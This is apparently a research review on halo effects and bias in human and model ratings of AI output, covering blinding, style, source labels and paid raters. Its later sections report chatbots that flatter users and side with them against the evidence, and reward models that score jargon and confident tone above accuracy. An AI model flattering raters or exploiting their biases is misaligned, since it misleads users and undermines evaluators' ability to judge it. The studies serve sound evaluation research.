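An evaluator with no particular feelings about the chatbot might also give matching ratings because she fails to tell the criteria apart. If the form asks about "honesty" and "accuracy" without defining either, she may read them as the same question and give both the same score.

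The right remedy depends on the mechanism. Clearer definitions should help a physician who confuses honesty with accuracy, but they won't do much for one who knows what honesty means and overrates the chatbot's honesty because she likes the chatbot. Editing out the sympathetic phrases should help if sympathy was the salient feature, but it may do little if the ratings reflect a general liking for the chatbot.

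Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994), in *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models*, set up rating conditions to favour each of three possible causes of halo. General-impression halo appeared even in the conditions designed to favour the other two. They concluded that halo is a single phenomenon, the influence of a general impression on specific ratings. That may not hold for ratings of AI. Most people have long practice at telling friendly colleagues from competent ones, but few have settled ideas about how honesty differs from accuracy in a language model, so raters could easily confuse criteria more often when they rate AI.

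### How noise can hide halo

A simple model shows why correlations are a poor guide to illusory halo. Write the rating of a system on trait $a$ as

$$R_a = T_a + G + E_a$$

where $T_a$ is the true level of the trait, $G$ is the rater's general impression of the system, and $E_a$ is random error in that one rating. The same $G$ enters her ratings of every trait. Give each trait a variance of 1 and let two traits truly correlate at $\rho$. Let the impression have variance $g$ and each error have variance $e$, and assume that the impression and the errors are independent of the traits and of one another. The two ratings then correlate at

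$$r = \frac{\rho + g}{1 + g + e}$$

The evaluator's overall impression of the system raises the correlation between two trait ratings because it affects both, while error lowers the correlation because it makes each rating vary more without adding to what they share.

Suppose that accuracy and honesty truly correlate at 0.30 across chatbots. One physician has an impression variance of 0.5 and an error variance of 0.5. Her ratings correlate at $0.80/2.00 = 0.40$, so comparing them with the true correlation would reveal her halo. A second physician has an impression variance of 0.1 and an error variance of 0.9. Her ratings correlate at $0.40/2.00 = 0.20$, which is below 0.30 and would suggest no halo, or even the opposite. But without her general impression, the correlation would have been $0.30/1.90$, or about 0.16, so she does have a halo, which the error in her ratings hides.

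| True correlation | Impression variance | Error variance | Correlation without the impression | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The physician in the last row is exactly as noisy and as impressionable as the one in the first. Her halo would escape notice because the traits she rates really do go together closely. In general, the observed correlation exceeds the true one only if

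$$g > \frac{\rho\, e}{1-\rho}$$

The impression's variance has to be more than about 0.43 times the error variance when the true correlation is 0.30, and more than four times when it is 0.80.

Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, showed people sets of videotaped performances in which the true correlation between traits (true halo) varied widely. Raters overestimated this correlation only when it was small. The correlations between their ratings differed reliably only when the true correlations were extremely different, so a high correlation between two ratings is weak evidence of how closely the traits themselves are related.

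Several researchers had found ratings that correlated less than the true traits did, and they called this "negative halo error". In *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990) reanalysed two sets of data, including Murphy and Reynolds's, and argued that ordinary positive halo can look negative when the ratings are also not perfectly accurate. The second physician is an example.

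### Correlated ratings of AI systems

People who rate AI output on several scales often give scores that move closely together, and researchers disagree about what this means. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset for training reward models, annotators scored answers from 0 to 4 on several attributes. Their scores for correctness and helpfulness correlated at 0.943. Illusory halo could produce a correlation this high, but so could the fact that wrong answers seldom help anyone. Coherence correlated with helpfulness at only 0.498, which is some evidence against a strong general impression, since that should have raised coherence scores along with the rest. This evidence isn't decisive, because most of the answers were coherent, and scores that barely vary are unlikely to correlate strongly with anything.

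*Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports ratings of seven audio models for overall satisfaction, understanding, naturalness, response quality and task effectiveness. The correlations between these scales ranged from 0.52 to 0.79 across single conversations, and were all above 0.94 across the models' average scores. The researchers take response quality and task effectiveness to be related aspects of how useful a model is, and do not use halo to explain the correlations. The formula predicts higher correlations between averages, because averaging shrinks the error and leaves some combination of true association and whatever impressions the raters share. Either way, publishing all five average scores for these models adds little information to publishing one.

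Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, interpret a similar pattern as halo. They recruited 124 crowd workers to rate 200 conversations about films on 18 scales. Both speakers were people, with the one making recommendations standing in for an AI system. Satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to purchase formed the tightest cluster, and accuracy, usefulness, transparency and ease of use formed another. The researchers conclude that most of the scales reflected a single signal of quality. But somebody who recommends the right films deserves more trust and gives more satisfaction, so some of this correlation is presumably true halo, and the study can't show how much.

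Ratings of humanness and rapport fell outside the main clusters in that study, which may mean raters could separate these traits from overall quality. Noise may explain part of this. The estimated reliability of a conversation's average score was 0.69 for accuracy but only 0.41 for humanness. If the errors in the two averages are independent, the averages can correlate at no more than $\sqrt{0.69 \times 0.41}$, about 0.53, however closely the traits go together. But noise doesn't explain everything, because novelty also fell outside the main clusters, while user control, with the same reliability of 0.59, joined a cluster.

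An experiment that changes the rating procedure can distinguish true halo from illusory halo better than a table of correlations can. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 model judges score student essays on several criteria, and measured halo after statistically adjusting the scores for essay quality and judge severity. When each judge scored each criterion in a separate request instead of all at once, halo fell by half. The essays were the same, so true halo can't have fallen. Unless the separate requests merely made the scores noisier, much of the halo in the combined requests was illusory. An initial comparison with trained human raters suggested that the judges showed at least as much halo as the humans, but a check in which both used the same scoring scheme found no credible excess.

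### The call for a moratorium on halo indices

Researchers on workplace ratings had run into these difficulties long before. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles and found that researchers defined and measured rating errors inconsistently. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, challenged the standard view of halo. On that view, halo is a common rater error with true and illusory components. It occurs when a general evaluation influences specific judgments, and it inflates the correlations between ratings. The view also holds that halo does harm, so evaluators should avoid or remove it. Murphy and his colleagues argued that every major element of this view was wrong or problematic. They called for a moratorium on using halo indices, which measure how closely a rater's scores move together, as outcome measures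 in applied research. Their reasons were that nobody could separate true halo from illusory halo in these indices, and that it was often unclear whether halo did any damage.

The worked cases support their complaint about the indices. A company that ranked its two physicians by how strongly each one's ratings correlated would learn little about which one was less accurate. The complaint has much less force against experiments like Nisbett and Wilson's, which hold the thing rated fixed and change how much the rater likes it. The complaint also didn't settle what halo is. A year later, Lance and his co-authors still defined it as the influence of a general impression.

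Halo is also hard to manage in practice because a rater who shows a lot of it on one occasion may not do so on the next. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, found that halo was moderately stable when the same raters judged the same people in the same film clips. When the behaviour they watched changed, the stability coefficient averaged 0.20, and when the people changed as well, it averaged 0.18. Real ratings of teachers gave similarly low figures. Crude halo measures could explain some of the instability, but the measures were steady enough when nothing else changed. Murphy and Anhalt concluded that halo depends partly on the particular rating situation.

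A company can't eliminate halo by testing its experts once and keeping those who show little of it, because a physician who rated version A's traits quite separately may let a favorable impression of version B influence all of its ratings. Statistical models that identify halo-prone raters, such as the one in *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026), which uses rating times, may also need refitting for each new system.

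### Can halo make ratings more accurate?

Murphy, Jako and Anhalt also doubted that halo always does harm. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of a type of selection interview, summarises their argument. If a rater's overall impression is a valid guide to the specific qualities she then rates, letting it influence those ratings can make them more valid, and suppressing it can do more harm than good.

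Some arithmetic shows when this works. Suppose a physician has noisy evidence about a chatbot's accuracy and equally noisy evidence about its honesty. Each trait has a variance of 1, and her evidence about each contains independent error, also with a variance of 1. If she rates accuracy only on the evidence about accuracy, her ratings correlate with true accuracy at $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71. Now suppose that she shows complete halo, averaging all her evidence and giving the result as her score for both traits. Her accuracy ratings then correlate with true accuracy at

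$$\frac{1+\rho}{\sqrt{4+2\rho}}$$

If accuracy and honesty truly correlate at 0.80, this comes to 0.76. Halo has then improved her ratings, because evidence about honesty is also indirect evidence about accuracy. If the two traits correlate at 0.30, it comes to 0.61 and halo has made her ratings worse. The two methods do equally well at a true correlation of about 0.62.

The improvement from halo comes with a loss of detail. A physician with complete halo gives each chatbot identical scores for accuracy and honesty, so she can never report that one is accurate but dishonest. The improvement also depends on a correlation between traits that a developer can break. If warm chatbots have usually been accurate, warmth is a useful clue to accuracy until somebody trains a chatbot mainly for warmth.

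Goffin, Jelley and Wagner (2003), in *Is halo helpful?*, tested directly whether halo makes ratings more accurate. They randomly assigned 160 people to a halo-inducing condition or a control condition, showed them videotaped job performances, and had them rate the performances a day later. Inducing halo made no significant difference to accuracy, although the experiment had plenty of statistical power. The researchers suggest that only naturally occurring halo may be beneficial. They could be right, since an impression that raters form themselves may contain more information than one an experimenter induces. But natural impressions can also mislead. The interview study describes research in which people rated photographs of university students. Their ratings of attractiveness correlated highly with their ratings of intelligence and expected academic performance, but not with the students'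 actual performance. Halo could in theory make ratings more accurate, but evaluators shouldn't count on that when rating a new AI system.

### Doctor Fox and the protection of expertise

Critics who doubt that expertise protects evaluators from charm often cite a lecture that Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly described in 1973. They gave an actor the name Dr. Myron Fox, an impressive false biography and a talk called "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The talk combined double talk, invented words, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, and he delivered it with great energy. The audiences, 55 people in all, included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. They rated the lecture very favourably, and according to Armstrong (1980) none of them realised it was nonsense. *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz,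 2014) reports that nine said they had read Fox's publications.

These listeners were experts, but not in game theory, so the lecture tested whether being highly educated protects people outside their own field. It had no comparison group, and the organisers introduced Fox as an authority, so his title may have contributed to his ratings. The questions also favoured him. *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a Norwegian review of the research, mentions items on whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, presented it in an interesting way and stimulated the listeners' thinking, and a person could honestly answer yes to all three about a lecture with no content.

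Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, ran a controlled version in which they filmed the same actor giving six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. Each lecture covered 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, and he gave one expressive and one flat version at each level. Nobody introduced him this time. The analysis covered 207 students, who each saw one lecture, rated it on an 18-item questionnaire and took a 26-question test on the subject.

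| Points covered | Expressive: mean rating | Expressive: mean test score | Flat: mean rating | Flat: mean test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

Cutting the lecture from 26 content points to 4 lowered the lecturer's rating by 14.3 rating points when he was flat, but by only 4.1 when he was expressive. The smaller drop was not statistically significant, even though students who heard less content scored lower on the test. Expressiveness raised his rating by 9.3 to 23.6 points, depending on the content. My simple model of halo, in which the general impression adds the same amount to every rating, therefore doesn't fit these results, and subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the ratings.

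However, students who saw the expressive version scored higher on the test at every level of content. If good teaching means that students learn, expressiveness was partly evidence of good teaching, so the ratings were not simply wrong. The expressive lecture with 4 points and the flat one with 26 produced the same average test score, 9.5.

Later studies disagreed about how much a lecturer's enthusiasm affects ratings of other traits. Strømsø describes a 1979 experiment by Meier and Feldhusen in which enthusiasm raised ratings on every dimension of the form, including those unrelated to enthusiasm, while content affected only ratings of how well the lecturer explained things. But when Marsh and Ware reanalysed the earlier experiments in 1982, splitting the overall score into separate factors, they found that enthusiasm mainly affected ratings of enthusiasm, and content affected ratings of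 the lecturer's knowledge. Among students who expected a reward for doing well on the test, only content made a difference.

The best evidence on subject knowledge comes from *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (Peer and Babad, 2014), which showed the original film to several groups of students. The students rated Fox favourably, as the first audiences had, and a warning about the tendency to agree with questionnaire statements made no difference. According to Strømsø, students in one group who had studied game theory recognised in conversation that the content was meaningless, yet still rated Fox as engaging and entertaining. Peer and Babad also asked whether the students had learned anything, a question missing from the 1973 questionnaire. Most said they had not. Kurtz reports that almost all of them said this, but Strømsø went through the detailed results and found that about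 30% felt they had learned something.

Expertise thus seems to protect answers to specific questions about content more than it protects overall ratings. A physician who knows the right dose has a good chance of catching a wrong one if she is asked to check it, but she may not use that knowledge if she is asked only to rate the answer overall. Doctor Fox was also an easy case, because his whole lecture was nonsense. A chatbot is more likely to give a fluent answer that is sound except for one wrong number, and the Doctor Fox studies did not test whether experts would notice such an error.

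## Style and source labels in ratings of AI output

A fluent answer with a few wrong facts is harder to judge than Doctor Fox's nonsense. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had the language model GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways each, and they edited answers by hand where it hadn't followed instructions. Some answers were correct, some deliberately included minor or major factual errors, and some had correct facts but many spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. Judges saw two answers to the same question and picked the better one or declared a tie.

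The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 people whom Wu and Aji call experts, and the models GPT-4 and Claude-1. The researchers converted the judges' choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Every kind of answer starts at 1000, and one rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
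|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Grammar mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowd workers slightly preferred a long answer with several major errors to a short correct one. One of these long answers recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to combat stress. Experts rated the short correct answer much higher than the one with major errors, but no higher than a long answer with several minor errors. Both models preferred the long answer with minor errors to the short correct one, and both lowered their ratings more for bad grammar than for major factual errors.

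Some of this preference for length was legitimate, because the judging criteria included the level of detail. A second round asked about accuracy separately, but length still influenced the experts' ratings. They rated the short correct answers 1040 for accuracy and the long correct ones 1180, even though the short answers contained no errors. GPT-4's ratings differed much less, at 1158 and 1200.

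Wu and Aji report that experts had the smallest bias toward long answers. The Elo ratings support this more clearly when experts are compared with models than with crowd workers. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 386 points with GPT-4 as the judge, 133 with experts and 121 with crowd workers. The experts judged only 200 pairs in the first round, so small gaps in their ratings could be chance. Each expert had a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but Wu and Aji deliberately chose questions that needed no special knowledge. The study therefore didn't test whether a physician would catch a wrong dose in a well-written paragraph.

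### Confident answers and hidden errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how confident answers sounded by giving language models hidden instructions to respond either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked answers that contained factual errors. Because a change of tone might also change how many errors a model makes, the researchers checked some of the answers themselves.

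| Tone of the answers | Share with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Share with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers and the researchers ranked the three tones in opposite orders of accuracy. The crowd workers rated the assertive answers as the most accurate, but those answers were probably the least accurate. The researchers checked 300 answers across five conditions, or about 60 for each tone, so the differences they found between tones are uncertain. They also knew what they were testing and could have looked harder for errors in confident answers. But they found errors in assertive answers eleven times as often as the crowd workers did, and closer scrutiny probably doesn't explain all of that gap.

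Complex vocabulary had no comparable effect. Crowd workers reported about as many factual errors in answers full of technical terms as in answers written for a child. A company therefore can't assume that every expert-sounding style will mislead its raters, and has to test each style separately.

Hosking and his colleagues had models write a new answer for each tone, so the content changed along with the style. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, kept the content more constant. They had a model rewrite an answer to add one feature: more length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then had it rewrite the result to remove the feature, and compared the two rewritten versions, since both carry the traces that rewriting leaves in a text. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

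On average, these people slightly disliked the added features, which correlated with their choices at −0.12. For a reward model trained on preference data, the correlation was +0.36. People and reward models agreed most about list formatting, and the models chose the list 89.5% of the time. The two groups disagreed most about vagueness and jargon, where the reward models went against the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

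The training data may partly explain why a reward model trained on people's choices gave higher scores to jargon that people disliked. When only one of two answers in that data used jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon often comes with knowledge, and the annotators may have been choosing the knowledge. The rewriting separated jargon from knowledge, and people no longer favoured the jargon, but the reward model still scored it higher. So a correlation between a style and high ratings in a company's data doesn't show that the style misled anyone, which is a problem for statistical methods that adjust scores for length and style.

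### When style is part of the quality

Like clear prose, a good layout counts toward helpfulness but not toward accuracy. Numbered steps make instructions for an adrenaline injector easier to follow in an emergency, but they don't affect whether the stated dose is correct. A vague answer may deserve full marks for accuracy because it contains no false statements, but still be of little help.

Confidence is a harder case, because it can be evidence of accuracy. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly, and sounds confident in 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 78% of its answers sound confident, and about 92% of those are correct. A physician who trusts its confident answers more than its hesitant ones is reasoning well. Now suppose the developer trains the chatbot to sound confident all the time. Only 80% of its confident answers are now correct, but a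 physician who has learned to trust the tone will still expect about 92%.

Training on human ratings may make models more assertive without anyone intending it. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. They also compared Llama 2, which was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, with Command, which had used preference scores differently. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. The two models differed in other ways too, and the researchers call this preliminary evidence.

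### Labels that say who wrote the text

A source label is easier to study than style because an experimenter can change it without changing the text. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used 30 texts from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's 1947 book *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each text. Participants saw both versions and chose the one that better matched the named style. They were randomly assigned to see no labels, true labels, or swapped labels that credited each text to the other author.

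| Who chose | AI text chosen, no labels | AI text chosen, true labels | AI text chosen, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

People chose GPT-4's text 13.7 percentage points more often when it was labeled as human-written than when it was labeled as AI-written. When models judged the text, the difference was 34.3 points. In a second study, 14 models judged texts written by all 14 of them, and the difference was 25.8 points, so the effect doesn't depend on GPT-4's writing.

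The human label named Queneau and his translator, while the AI label read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so some of the effect could come from Queneau's fame. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found a similar bias, but they used only the models as judges. It is therefore unknown how much of the 13.7-point effect among people came from respect for Queneau.

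In one of the styles, the lipogram, the text must not contain the letter "e", a rule anyone can check. Queneau's version in Wright's translation obeys it, while GPT-4's breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 28.9% of the time under true labels and 63.9% of the time when it was labeled as human work. One of them praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". Among people, 12 of 31 chose it under true labels and 6 of 33 under swapped labels. With so few people the drop may be chance, but there is no sign that the human label led them to excuse the mistakes. Having an objective rule seems to have kept the label from swaying people, but it didn't help models that failed to apply the rule.

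The models also had to explain their choices, and their reasons often changed with the labels. Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of explanations in which one model discussed the same two texts under true and swapped labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. When both explanations appealed to the rules of the style, they favoured different texts in 30.1% of cases, compared with 9.0% when both appealed to clarity. Explanations described Wright's phonetic Cockney as deeply committed to the accent when the label credited it to a person, and as a caricature when the label credited it to an AI. Benchmarks such as *GDPval* ask human experts to justify their choices in writing. If people rationalise as these models did, a sensible justification does little to show that a label had no influence.

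Literary style is partly a matter of taste, so perhaps labels matter less when there is a better and a worse answer. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues tested this with 505 Americans in *Label Over Logic* (2026). Each participant read 32 comments on news articles and rated their logic from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a slippery slope or an appeal to tradition. People had written all of the comments with AI assistance, and the text was the same whatever the label.

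| Label | Mean rating of the fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by an AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Participants rated the sound comments about the same under every label, with an overall average of 3.84, so without a label these comments scored about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones. The human label cut that gap to about half a point. Fallacious comments with an AI label scored about the same as those with no label, so the error came from trusting the human label, not from prejudice against AI. Landy and Sigall found a similar pattern in 1974, when an author's attractiveness raised ratings of a poor essay more than those of a good one.

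Participants who saw one of the two labels that put the human first also finished faster, in about 25 minutes instead of 28. They may have checked the reasoning less carefully because they trusted its source. As with the Doctor Fox lectures, subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the ratings, because the label had not raised the ratings of the sound comments.

The three main models in this study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave nearly the same ratings whatever the label. This conflicts with Haverals and Martin's finding that models were more biased than people. Their models were mostly older and compared two texts side by side with contrasting labels, whereas Nahar and colleagues' models rated one comment at a time. Labels may also affect judgments of logic less than judgments of style. A company that wants to use a model as a judge would need to test that model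 on the company's own task.

### How to blind a rating

The obvious way to stop a label from influencing a rater is to hide it. If the company with chatbot versions A and B wants its physician to rate them blind, it should hide the versions' names, their developer, which one is newer, and anything other raters have said about them. It should also remove giveaways from the answers, such as a chatbot introducing itself by name or a layout that only one version uses. Whoever removes them should apply the same rules to both versions, without checking which is which.

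The order of the answers matters too. In Wu and Aji's study, crowd workers and both models tended to favour the answer they saw first, while the experts tended to favour the second. The researchers therefore used both orders for every pair. The company could do the same, or randomise the order for each question. It should also give every answer a new code. If all of B's answers are labelled "System 2", a physician who likes the first ten will expect to like the eleventh, and the halo effect biases her ratings again even though she doesn't know what System 2 is. Somebody who doesn't rate any answers should keep the list matching codes to systems until all the scores are final.

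A company should also check afterwards whether the blinding worked, by asking raters to guess which system wrote each answer. If a fraction $p$ of guesses come from real recognition and the rest are coin flips between two systems, the expected share of correct guesses is

$$g = p + \frac{1-p}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 2g - 1$$

Suppose the physician guesses right for 62 of 100 pairs. That is more than chance would usually produce, and it suggests that she recognised the source in about 24 of them.

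A physician can guess the source correctly even if nothing gave it away. If B is better and she assumes that the newer version is better, she will often guess right just by judging quality well. The company should therefore ask for the reason behind each guess. A reason such as "it always ends with a question" is cause for concern, while "it was more thorough" is not. The company should also look at wrong guesses, because a physician who mistakes A for a famous laboratory's chatbot may rate it higher for that reason.

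Medical researchers sometimes test blinding by having staff guess which group each participant was in. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors*, a review, describes a pilot trial in which these guesses were significantly associated with the true groups, possibly because participants had accidentally revealed something. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (2026) found 18 trials whose outcomes depended on an assessor's rating. Researchers reported blinding the assessors in all 18, but didn't explain how in five of them.

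Even when blinding removes the effect of the label, it leaves the effect of style.

### How much unblinded assessors exaggerate

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens without blinding, because some clinical trials have used both blinded and unblinded assessors for the same patients. This comes close to the counterfactual test, because the researchers prevent knowledge of who received the treatment from influencing the blinded assessors.

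*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the outcomes. Most outcomes were matters of judgment, such as whether a wound had healed. The review compared the two groups' odds ratios, meaning the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times that of the blinded assessors, which made the treatment look 36% better by this measure. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.43 to 0.96, so the true exaggeration could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 57%.

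Suppose that half the patients in a control group fail to recover (odds of 1) and that blinded assessors find an odds ratio of 0.50, which means that a third of the treated patients fail to recover. If unblinded assessors find an odds ratio 0.64 times as large, it is 0.32, and they judge that about 24% of the treated patients failed to recover. If the two groups are equally large, a different verdict on fewer than 5% of all the patients is enough to produce that difference. In the actual trials, the median share of changed verdicts was 3%. A company's blinded and unblinded experts could therefore agree about almost every answer and still reach different conclusions about which chatbot is better.

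A companion review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), covers graded scales, which are closer to a physician's score from 1 to 5. Across 16 trials, unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 68% (confidence interval 14% to 230%), a difference of 0.23 standard deviations.

Later estimates are lower. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) combined three studies that compared assessors within the same trials and found a ratio of 0.86, an exaggeration of 14%. They found only one study that compared different trials and adjusted for other differences between them. Its ratio was 1.04, meaning no exaggeration, but they rate that evidence as very uncertain. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) compared 858 trials and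 found a ratio of 1.00 for side effects overall and almost the same ratio for subjective side effects.

Some of this disagreement may come from what the assessors were hoping to see. A surgeon may badly want her operation to have worked but have no particular hope about how many headaches it causes. The comparisons between different trials are also weaker evidence, because blinded and unblinded trials may differ in many other ways. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) found no effect when it pooled objective and subjective outcomes, but clear exaggeration for subjective outcomes alone. However, its main figures for subjective outcomes come from Hróbjartsson's two reviews, so they aren't independent confirmation.

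For ratings of AI, the direction of these results is more useful than any particular percentage. An expert scoring a chatbot's empathy has at least as much room for judgment as a surgeon inspecting a wound, and a company's own staff may hope the new version wins. Blinding is better than fixing the scores later because, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analysis can reliably correct for this kind of bias once it has entered a trial.

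### Raters who recognise AI text

Blinding works only if raters can't identify the source from the text, and some people are very good at this. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, tested this with 300 articles, half written by journalists and half by language models given the same headlines. Five people who often used language models for writing judged every article without training or feedback, and their majority vote was wrong about only one.

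Four people who seldom or never used language models for writing did little better than chance at identifying which of the first 60 articles were written by AI. They correctly identified 56.7% of the AI articles but also labeled about half of the human ones as AI. Yet their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, close to the frequent users' 4.39. Asking raters whether they could tell the source is therefore a poor substitute for having them guess and counting the correct answers.

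The frequent users relied on words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", on formulaic sentences and on vaguely optimistic endings. As a group, they weren't fooled when a model paraphrased the articles or was told to write more like a human, although one of the five missed every article that OpenAI's o1-pro wrote under those instructions. Another, who had never used Claude, did worse on its text, so part of the skill may be familiarity with a particular model.

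Russell and colleagues tested five skilled people on models from 2024, and newer models may write differently. The task was to tell AI writing from human writing rather than one chatbot's from another's, so the study bears most directly on evaluations like *GDPval*, in which experts compare AI work with that of professionals. Professionals increasingly use these models at work, so an expert panel may include many people who can recognise AI text without a label. If these raters treat text they recognise as AI-written the way Haverals and Martin's participants treated correctly labelled text, removing the label will not change their ratings.

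A company could recruit experts who rarely use AI, but they may be hard to find and may know less about how AI answers go wrong. It could also have an editor rewrite all the answers in one style, but this risks changing the quality it wants to measure. When every answer comes from an AI system, the company can tell raters so. Raters then have no reason to trust one answer more because they think a person wrote it, though they may still recognise a favourite chatbot.

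### Pressure from the side that pays

Knowing who hired them can also influence raters, even when they don't know who made the thing they are rating. This has long been a concern in courts, because each side in a trial can pay its own expert. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues tested for this bias in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others into believing they were working for the defence.

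The experts scored each offender on two widely used instruments, which Big Think identifies as Hare's Psychopathy Checklist and the Static-99R, which predicts whether sex offenders will offend again. Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) reports a difference of up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normal, a difference that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

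These specialists were working in their own field with established scoring rules, so expertise and a detailed form were not enough to protect them from bias. They didn't recognise it in themselves either. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie sent participants their scores afterwards and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias. They generally named people unlike themselves. Public employees named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones.

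An AI company that pays experts to evaluate its own chatbot puts them in a similar position to the forensic experts, who shifted their scores after merely learning which side they were on. The company's experts could likewise favor it without being asked. When the evaluation compares two companies' chatbots, an intermediary can hire the experts and conceal which company is paying. That is much harder when an expert spends several hours interviewing one chatbot whose name she knows. In that case, the company could let an outside body, or even a competitor, hire a second group of experts to assess the same chatbot. If the company assigns experts to the two groups at random, the difference between the groups' average scores estimates how much the client's identity affects the ratings.

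## Flattery and persuasion: traits that act on the person rating them

A company can hide a chatbot's name from the physician rating it, and an intermediary can hide who is paying her, but neither can hide flattery in the answers she has to read. Flattery is part of *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user against the evidence. It can distort a rating of accuracy in two ways. The physician may come to like the chatbot and score it higher on everything, which is the ordinary halo effect. She may also become more confident in her existing beliefs, which she uses to judge whether its answers are right.

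### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measures how often 11 language models endorse what their users have done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

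The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 members of the American public. In two, participants imagined that they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the estimated effect of getting the endorsing version instead of the critical one, on scales that run up to 7.

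| Rating | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

The endorsing replies affected the participants' behaviour as well as the ratings. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had received endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical ones.

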